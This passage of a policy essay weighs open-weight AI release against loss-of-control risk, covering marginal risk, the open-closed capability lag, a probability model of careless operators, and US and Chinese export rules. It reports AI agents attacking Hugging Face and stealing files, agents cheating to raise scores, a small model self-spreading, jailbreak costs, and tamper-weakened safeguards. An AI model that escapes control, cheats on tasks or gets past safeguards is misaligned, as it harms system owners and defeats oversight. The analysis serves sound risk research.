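Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems. Their review has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*, which supports filtering, but it leaves open how well filtering works across languages and in larger models, and whether a model could piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents.

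Safeguards added after the main training remain weak. Their inventors often report that they withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but when other teams attack them, even the best fail after several hundred training steps. There is no standard test of resistance to tampering, and an attack that fails with one set of settings may succeed with another.

Recognising copies after release is also difficult. Developers can build an identifying mark into a model, but common changes such as fine-tuning or compressing the weights can make the mark undetectable. With current methods, tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of comparisons. This matters for loss of control because people have to find runaway copies before they can stop them.

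Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to share a model without giving up all control over it. A developer could release most of the weights and keep the rest on its own server, so that no copy would work without the server. The developer could then still disable every copy, provided attackers could not reconstruct the missing weights. Nobody yet knows how hard that would be for large models. The constant exchange with the server would also slow the model down. Another option is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

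Few developers report using even the existing methods for reducing the risks of open weights. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. The documentation for six families described some selection of training data for safety. Only OpenAI's documentation described tests of a tampered model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

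Developers must therefore rely heavily on tests before release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

### Dangerous knowledge and the tendency to act alone

None of the three studies tested whether a model would resist being stopped or copy itself unprompted. The Financial Times looked at refusals, O'Brien and colleagues at biological knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues at biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks self-improvement, the category closest to autonomy, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level and that further training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

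O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data removes precise scientific knowledge more effectively than general habits, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources, but general habits do not depend on particular facts. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. The hypothesis suggests that filtering might not remove a tendency toward autonomous action either, though none of these experiments tested this.

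If this holds, a habit of pressing on past limits would be hard to filter out, particularly when it comes from training on long tasks. Removing the knowledge needed for self-replication would also make an agent less useful, because programmers want it to move files, install software and start servers. Hacking skill poses a similar problem, and Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence among the open questions about filtering.

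In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Safeguards added after the main training quickly stopped working, while the effect of filtering the training data lasted. A company adapting an open model to its own documents could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it. The experiment measured knowledge of biology, but if restraints on autonomous action wear off in the same way, a careless user could accidentally cause a loss of control.

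The security firm Gray Swan has measured how often agents cheat to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's agents had a similar aim when they attacked Hugging Face. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases. Keeping weights private evidently does not make a model behave well, but it lets the developer correct the behaviour for every user later.

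### Is publication uniquely irreversible?

Critics can object that hosted safeguards fail too. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading hosted models. It looked for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search cost more than $14,200 on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none.

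These were basic attacks built from published techniques, so the two models that resisted them may still be vulnerable to a more skilled attacker. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that testers broke every system they tried, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee protection against misuse, and an attacker may not need open weights at all. But a provider that learns of a jailbreak can block it for everyone, while a publisher cannot put the safeguards back into an altered copy. For loss of control, a host's slowness to notice trouble, as at OpenAI in July, is a more serious failure than a jailbreak, but the host can still shut its model down.

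Closed weights can also be stolen, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights any more than published ones. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a capable agent can steal a company's private files, but weights are much larger. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives a watchful company some chance to interrupt the transfer.

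A thief has reasons to keep stolen weights secret, whereas a publisher makes them available to everyone at once, including people who will run agents carelessly. If a foreign intelligence service is likely to steal a model anyway, withholding the weights does little to keep it from that service, but still prevents thousands of others from running it unless the thief publishes the weights.

Hardware is a stronger practical constraint. Few people can afford the chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most of its users will probably go through a hosting company. Those companies can monitor traffic, suspend accounts and stop offering the model. In the example of the faulty agent, the publisher could reach a large share of users by persuading a few hosts to act. For many users, this would come close to a recall, but the hosts may be in different countries and have no duty to help.

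This hardware constraint weakens as people rent chips and as smaller models improve. The Qwen model that spread in Air and colleagues' demonstration needs only one chip. One person can also alter a model and upload the result for others to use. Hardware limits therefore make a partial recall most practical for the largest open models and help little with small ones, which can run on far more machines.

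## Whom a limit would delay

A release limit delays only people who have no other way to get the model or a similar one. A spy agency can steal the weights, a criminal can buy access through a middleman, and anyone can download a rival's model if one exists. The people whose access matters for misuse are also not the ones whose access matters most for loss of control.

### Marginal risk

Participants in the debate usually account for substitutes by measuring marginal risk, an approach that comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Marginal risk is the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already pose. If a search engine already returns the script for a scam, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

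*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. A reviewer specifies the threat and describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The reviewer then presents evidence of what publishing the weights would add, judges how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and cyberattacks, and found that earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of most of them. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because each study had covered only some of the steps. Models are now far more capable than they were in early 2024, so the findings are more out of date than the method.

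Their definition covers only intentional misuse, so a reviewer could follow all six steps without considering a well-meaning person who loses control of an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, separately from malicious use. The reviewer could easily extend the idea by comparing the chance of losing control with and without a release, but would then have to count a different group of people, including well-meaning users.

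Five real releases show the usefulness of marginal risk and its main weakness. The scores come from the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The index combines results from many tests into one number, and the range is Epoch's margin of uncertainty.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
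| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Suppose a reviewer approves any model that scores less than 4 points above the best one already in the table, a threshold made up for illustration. Every release would pass. Each range also overlaps the one before it, so the reviewer could doubt whether some of the improvements were real. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another release from this period, was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1.

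Yet Kimi K2.6 scores 9.4 points above the model that began the series eleven months earlier, and their ranges do not overlap. Four approvals, each easy to defend, added up to a gain larger than the 8 points that separated the best open and closed models on average in early 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone because of this danger.

A reviewer needs both figures. Refusing Kimi K2.6 would have kept only about 3.4 points of capability from the public, because Kimi K2.5 was already out. The total of 9.4 better indicates how capable a system anyone can now download, and so how much society has to prepare for. Refusals also change later comparisons. If the reviewer had blocked Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 would have stood 5.1 points above DeepSeek-V3.2 and also failed the test. This approach works only if one reviewer can refuse every publisher. The index also measures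 general ability rather than danger, so a model could gain a dangerous skill while rising only half a point, or rise five points without gaining any worrying skill.

### How far open models trail closed ones

When a developer keeps a model closed, the lag between closed and open models indicates roughly how long others must wait for a similar open model. Estimates of this lag differ because researchers have measured different things.

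| Measurement | What the tests cover | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, across many tests | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking: short tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, mostly building exploits | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last earlier date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous standard. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher lengthens the lag to six months.

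Both figures may be too low. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Leading laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, such as the research prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face. The index leaves out models without enough public results.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to problems that need a security expert. On these, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the second, models had to attack simulated company networks from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months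 earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking appeared to be closing. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Epoch AI combined about fifteen public tests into its hacking index, while AISI used its own tests, so the two results do not prove that the gap has widened again. But Epoch AI's estimate does suggest that open models did not catch up with closed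 ones in hacking during the summer.

None of these estimates measures loss of control directly. Hacking is the closest skill they measure, since an agent that spreads has to get into new machines. But AISI's simulated attacks start with access to the network, and the networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The lag helps predict when the public will have agents with a given level of skill, but not what those agents will do.

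### Kimi K3 as a foreign substitute

An American or British publication ban would bind developers in that country. It would not have stopped Moonshot from posting the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and people in both countries could have downloaded them that day. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, likewise argues that American chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

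Whether Kimi K3 replaces a closed American model depends on the job. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the two institutes ran before Moonshot released the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

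The difference was larger in a test of turning known flaws in a web browser's software into working exploits. The strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. They did not need to do anything similar for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

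For a government's hackers, then, Kimi K3 was at best a partial substitute, but for ordinary programming it was a much closer one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. This matters for loss of control because a careless operator wants an agent that can work overnight on an ordinary job, and doesn't need it to find the hardest exploits.

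Hardware requirements limit who can run the substitute independently. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, several times the number needed to hold its weights. People without enough hardware have to use the model through a hosting provider.

### Who gains capability from a release

Commey's paper turns the argument about delay into a mathematical model of misuse. It divides people into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue substitutes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many independent organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

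Suppose that when a developer withholds a model, each adversary or defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute, with the same chance of finding one in each week of waiting. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If someone has several independent routes to a substitute, the total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, an adversary who might steal a model at a rate of 0.5 per year or receive a foreign one at 0.45 per year has a total rate of 0.95 per year.

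Commey's baseline uses 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the developer publishes instead, everyone has the model from the first day. Publication therefore adds capability only where somebody would still have been waiting. The expected addition is q × e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that group. Setting q to 1 for everyone gives these results:

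| Time after the decision | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Attackers with no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | nearly 1 |

After a year, release gives the adversaries 0.39 of a unit of expected capability and the defenders 0.50. The adversaries gain less because more of them would have found a substitute anyway. Withholding the model would therefore have held back the defenders more than the adversaries it was aimed at. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the whole unit at any date, because they would hardly ever have found a substitute on their own.

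The defenders' advantage is sensitive to the assumed values. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), and the gains after a year are 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. With those values, release helps adversaries more for about the first seven months. If defenders instead find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, the order reverses completely, and after a year release adds 0.82 of a unit to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders.

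Release may be unwise even if defenders gain more from it than sophisticated adversaries do. If a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a sophisticated adversary's, then at the rates in the table, release has a net benefit of 0.11 after a year. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly 1, so they would cancel that benefit if they did only about a ninth as much harm per unit. This calculation leaves out any permanent loss from weights that nobody can recall.

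Commey combines these elements with the wider benefits of openness to compare four policies. The developer can keep the model behind gated access, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with almost no restrictions. Publishing with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the defenders' head start in 31%, gated access in 18% and nearly unrestricted publication in 7%.

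These shares depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Gated access was best in 8% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them. The amount of opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on how often gated access was best. It was best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least such misuse and in 38% in the quarter with the most. A government could learn a lot from the model if it knew how many casual attackers a release would create, but nobody has measured that number.

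The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are also assumptions. Commey states that the available evidence does not settle them, and that the lag between open and closed models does not measure how long any particular person would need to find and start using a substitute. A hospital, for example, may wait years to deploy a tool it could have downloaded on the first day.

In the model, each group's wait is also independent of the others, which leaves out events that supply every group at once, such as the publication of Kimi K3. If most substitutes arrive this way, adversaries lose much of their head start over defenders, and casual attackers get a substitute too. In the extreme case, where an equally capable foreign AI model appears after six months, the original release would add nothing to any group's capability by the end of the year, and all its effects, good and bad, would fall in the first six months.

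### One careless operator

The groups in Commey's model differ in intent, but an agent can escape control without anyone intending harm. A volunteer who maintains a piece of security software and leaves an agent running with the password to a cloud account would count as a defender. The model treats giving such people more capability purely as a benefit, although each of them is also another chance for an agent to escape control.

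Suppose each person who runs an open-weight agent has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of starting a system that nobody can stop. If there are n operators and they are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises as n grows.

| Independent operators | Chance of at least one loss of control |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
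| 100,000 | almost certain |

This is an illustration and not an estimate. It shows that careful behaviour by almost everyone may not be enough when the harm needs only one failure. A thousand defenders with good tools can offset a good deal of ordinary crime, but a thousand careful operators do not cancel out the careless one. (The same reasoning applies to the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, such as a single person releasing an engineered virus.)

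Every assumption in the calculation can be challenged, including the 1 in 10,000 chance. No open-weight system is known to have escaped control, so nobody can estimate the chance from experience. If it were 1 in a million, the risk from 10,000 operators would be about 1% instead of 63%. Operators also differ widely in the risk they pose. Most give their agents small tasks on machines without the chips to run a copy, and a few probably account for most of the danger.

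Operators are also not independent when they run the same model. Suppose one model in a hundred has a hidden fault that makes 1% of its operators lose control, and the other ninety-nine are safe. The average chance per operator is still 1 in 10,000, but the overall risk with 10,000 operators is now about 1%, the chance that the model has the fault. If it does, about a hundred agents escape. Shared faults therefore make loss of control less likely than the table suggests, but much harder to contain. Testing before release is also more likely to find them.

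Hosted models also have careless users, often far more of them. If the provider catches 99 of every 100 dangerous cases in time, 10,000 users of a hosted model present the same risk, about 1%, as 100 unsupervised operators. This assumes the provider is paying attention, and OpenAI's slowness in July 2026 shows that a provider may not be. A failure inside the provider could also affect thousands of agents at once.

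It is also uncertain whether one escaped system would be enough, since its copies might die out. The calculation counts only escapes that nobody can reverse, so the 1 in 10,000 figure includes a lot of uncertainty that isn't shown separately.

Substitutes matter as much for loss of control as for misuse. If 10,000 people already run a comparable open model and a new release attracts another 100, the chance of at least one loss of control rises from 63.2% to 63.6%. If no open model existed, those 100 people would create a 1% risk. If the new release only leads existing operators to switch models, it may add no risk, or may reduce it if the new model behaves better.

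Careless operators, unlike sophisticated adversaries, have no reason to steal weights or evade a provider's controls. They use whatever model is convenient. A limit would therefore hold them back almost completely while every capable developer observed it, but hardly at all once any developer published a good enough model.

### Is the delay worth having?

AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have some months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A developer that waits six months and finds no problem has lost only six months of benefits, whereas it cannot take back a model it has already published.

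Defenders may need every month of the delay. According to the summary of an October 2026 report by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The developers had already fixed the flaws, but users remained vulnerable until the update reached them. This is evidence about misuse. A spreading agent could exploit the same interval, though Epoch's summary does not describe one doing so.

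The case against delay is that it also holds back defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both have a point, since a successful defence is easy to copy but somebody still has to install it. Commey's results depend on how quickly defenders do so.

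Delay looks even worse when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Commey finds that withholding the model then leaves the state's capability unchanged and deprives its targets of a tool. A limit could then be justified only by the casual misuse and permanent losses it prevents. Loss of control is one of those permanent losses, so this argument against limits is weaker for loss of control than for espionage. A state that holds a model in secret adds a few operators, while publishing a similar one could add thousands.

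A limit that covers only some countries might also send people to a less careful publisher. If American developers stopped releasing open models, someone who wanted an open agent could choose Kimi K3, which attempted every kind of attack that British and American testers requested. It is unknown whether Kimi K3 would also be more likely to exceed its instructions, because the testers measured whether it would carry out harmful requests, not whether it would stay within its instructions on harmless tasks.

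Long delays were easier when few developers could build a strong model. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3. If a developer held back a frontier model for 264 days now, another developer would probably release an open model of similar ability first, based on most of the estimates above.

Careless operators may nevertheless wait longer for a matching open model than the four to seven months that well-equipped attackers wait. Few people own 64 AI chips, so the first open model to match a closed one will more likely have hundreds of independent operators than tens of thousands. Tens of thousands become realistic when a small model catches up. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, people who want to prepare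 for runaway agents have up to a year after a closed model appears, and only part of that time depends on whether anyone withholds the larger models.

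## Limits that governments have written or proposed

Withholding a model buys time only if a rule binds its developer before the files go out. American and Chinese officials have written or proposed several rules that bear on this since 2024. None of those in the table was in force in December 2026 as a ban on publishing weights. (The EU AI Act and the disclosure laws of some American states mostly make developers document and report on their models, which is a different kind of duty.)

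| Rule | Trigger | What it forbids | Open weights | Enforcer | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training costs | Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm; training without a means of shutdown | Covered, but the shutdown duty stops at copies the developer doesn't control | State attorney general | Vetoed, September 2024 |
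| US export rule of January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Sending closed weights abroad without a licence | Exempt | Commerce Department | Rescinded, May 2025 |
| US directive of June 2026 | Two named models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export to any foreign person without a licence | Not affected, since both models are closed | Commerce Department | A Fable model was in use again by mid-July |
| US Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities | Release of a model the government has judged unsafe | Unsettled | Federal government, with appeal to the courts | No published text in mid-September 2026 |
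| China's draft export catalogue | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank; separately, training on sensitive data | Export without a licence, or at all | Automatic licence; exempt once public | Ministry of Commerce | Consultation closed 15 November; still a proposal on 3 December |

### American rules before 2026

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut it down promptly. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most of its definition of critical harm concerned misuse, such as chemical weapons and attacks on infrastructure. But the definition also bore on loss of control, because it included cases where a model acting with little human oversight caused mass casualties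 or at least $500 million in damage through acts that would be crimes if a person did them.

The shutdown duty was the main problem for open models. Publishers objected that they could not shut down copies held by other people, and the bill's sponsor narrowed the duty to models and derivatives that the developer still controlled. Developers could then comply, but the duty barely applied once they had published the weights, so the bill limited open models mainly through its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

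The shutdown duty would have mattered inside the companies, because it applied from the start of training and so covered a developer's own agents before any decision about release. But a means of shutdown would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI noticed the attack only after it was over.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a test of size and cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security. Later evidence supports his objection. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that spread across several countries in the experiment by Air and colleagues.

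Two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being, because there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs set in advance, and act if those signs appeared. The weakness of this approach, as of any policy of monitoring open weights, is that a warning sign may appear only after the weights are public.

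The US export rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, but exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, on the reasoning that anyone could already download a better model. Each strong open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed models. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025.

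The exemption for published weights followed an old principle of American export law, which generally does not cover technology and software that are already public. The exemption looks odd if the concern is control, because a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner but not to post them for the whole world.

### Washington in 2026

On 12 June 2026, as Khawam recounts, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A Fable model was available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use one on its attack logs.

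The episode shows how much power a government has over a hosted model. One letter to one company was enough, and nobody had to find any copies. That power can also be blunt, since American customers lost a service that the order did not forbid them to use. But the directive did very little to guard against loss of control, because it restricted who could use the models and not what the models could do inside Anthropic.

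Three senators have been negotiating a more general law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

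In September, the negotiators still had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test models. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill, said it was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which are mainly risks of misuse. "Release" could mean putting a model on a website for customers, publishing its weights, or both. A power to block only the publication of weights would barely affect Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters named as holding the most advanced models, because they keep their best models closed.

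A ban on development would apply earlier than any of these limits. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets a kind of system rather than the way a developer shares it. Such a ban could in principle prevent an accident inside a laboratory, which a release limit cannot, but someone would have to decide in advance which training runs would lead to superintelligence.

### The tests in China's draft

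China, which publishes most of the strong open models, has made the most detailed proposal. On 16 October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue, dating from 2001, of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China used the catalogue in 2020 to restrict exports of algorithms, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

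Of the 40 entries, 23 concern AI. The draft would forbid the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One of the licensed entries covers the core technology of large models, which means their weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training and use. A model falls under this entry if it meets any of three tests.

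The first threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this threshold by 20 October. The highest estimate was around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

Parameter count is a more effective test than training compute. Four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters in October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Models this large can still fall below the compute threshold because Chinese laboratories often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The last model's name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active, so it would need about 175 trillion tokens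 of training to reach 10^26 FLOP. If every parameter were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A compute threshold copied from American rules would therefore miss most Chinese models.

Developers can get around a size test because they choose how many parameters a model has. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could stop just short of 2 trillion parameters. But models are generally getting larger. Neither DeepSeek nor Z.AI had reached 2 trillion in October, though both had models near or above 1 trillion, and Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

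The remaining test covers models in the global top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, particular skills, number of uses, training efficiency or safety. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and different rankings often differ in their results. A weak but popular model could need a licence. Read literally, the test could also cover a model ranked among the ten safest in the world. A model can also fall out of the top ten only because competitors improved.

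Separate entries in the draft depend on a model's training data. They would forbid the export of models that are offered as services and were trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and require a licence for those trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list two exceptions to the licence requirement. The first is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, provided the model has not materially advanced core research in the field concerned, the developer has taken precautions, and the outputs do not reproduce the data.

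Accounts of the draft differ on whether these tests are separate. The Straits Times describes the 2-trillion test as applying to models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treand the two tests as separate, as does the American law firm Akin in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The difference matters because, on the newspaper's reading, a 3-trillion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text could be exported without a licence. The law firms' reading is more likely to be right, since both go through the entries one by one.

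Other entries are more relevant to networked AI. The draft would require licences for agent technology that plans tasks, uses tools or coordinates several agents above set performance levels. Akin also lists a ban on exporting high-performance agents for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. These entries depend partly on what a system can do by itself, but they still regulate who abroad may have the technology, and a Chinese company could build and run the same agents at home.

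### Publishing to everyone is easier than selling to one customer

The draft treats a model differently depending on how it reaches people abroad. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Xinhua report (谢 and 黄, 2026), quotes a ministry spokesperson who explained that what matters is whether restricted technology itself leaves China. The table applies the ministry's full statement to one model that needs a licence.

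| How the model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft | Who can switch it off afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model | The developer |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Not an export of the model | The owner of the device |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence | The developer |
| As weights delivered to one foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence | The customer |
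| As weights published for anyone | An automatic licence before publication, no control after it | Each holder of a copy, separately |

The Chinese ministry does not count a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, because the customer gets only answers. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June. The ministry's position is more sensible with regard to loss of control, since a developer that keeps the weights can still withdraw the service.

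The last two rows are harder to defend on the same ground. A developer would need an ordinary licence to sell the weights to a single foreign bank, but only an automatic one to give them to everyone, including that bank. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development. Its full answers, reprinted by the technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe automatic licensing as close to export on filing. The controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or an academic paper.

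How easy this would be depends on details the ministry has not published. Akin says automatic authorisation "may be available" for restricted technologies. It is not available for the forbidden entries, so a company could not use open release to export a malicious-code generator it had kept private. The exception for lightweight versions is also vague. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to assume that calling something an on-device model qualifies it, because the public answers do not define the term.

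ChinaTalk argues that the exemption for public technology gives a company with a model above the thresholds a reason to publish it before the catalogue takes effect, because the model would then be free of controls. The limit is meant to slow the spread of the strongest models, but it could speed it up for a few months.

### What "human control" refers to

The ministry says one purpose of the draft is to keep AI under human control, which would make the draft one of the few national rules on model weights to aim at loss of control. But the ministry stated this purpose at the end of a passage about AI tools that write and alter malicious code. The spokesperson was concerned that non-state groups or other malicious actors might get such tools and use them against infrastructure, defence or government systems. The ban on exporting these tools responds to that risk of misuse.

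Elsewhere in the same answers, the ministry mentions working with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. It also gives "preventing technology from getting out of control" as a reason for the whole revision. Because the revision also covers gene therapy and solar panels, the phrase seems to mean losing track of who has a technology at least as much as losing control of a machine.

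ChinaTalk reads the entry on large models, like those on chips and computing clusters, as mainly a protection of intellectual property. It adds that Xi Jinping argued in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security, so for him the two aims are hardly separate. The thresholds fit this reading, because a top-ten place for training efficiency is better evidence of a valuable trade secret than of a model that might escape human control. The easy terms for open release fit less well, because publishing the weights gives away much of the secret. But China has gained users and influence from its open models and may not want to lose either.

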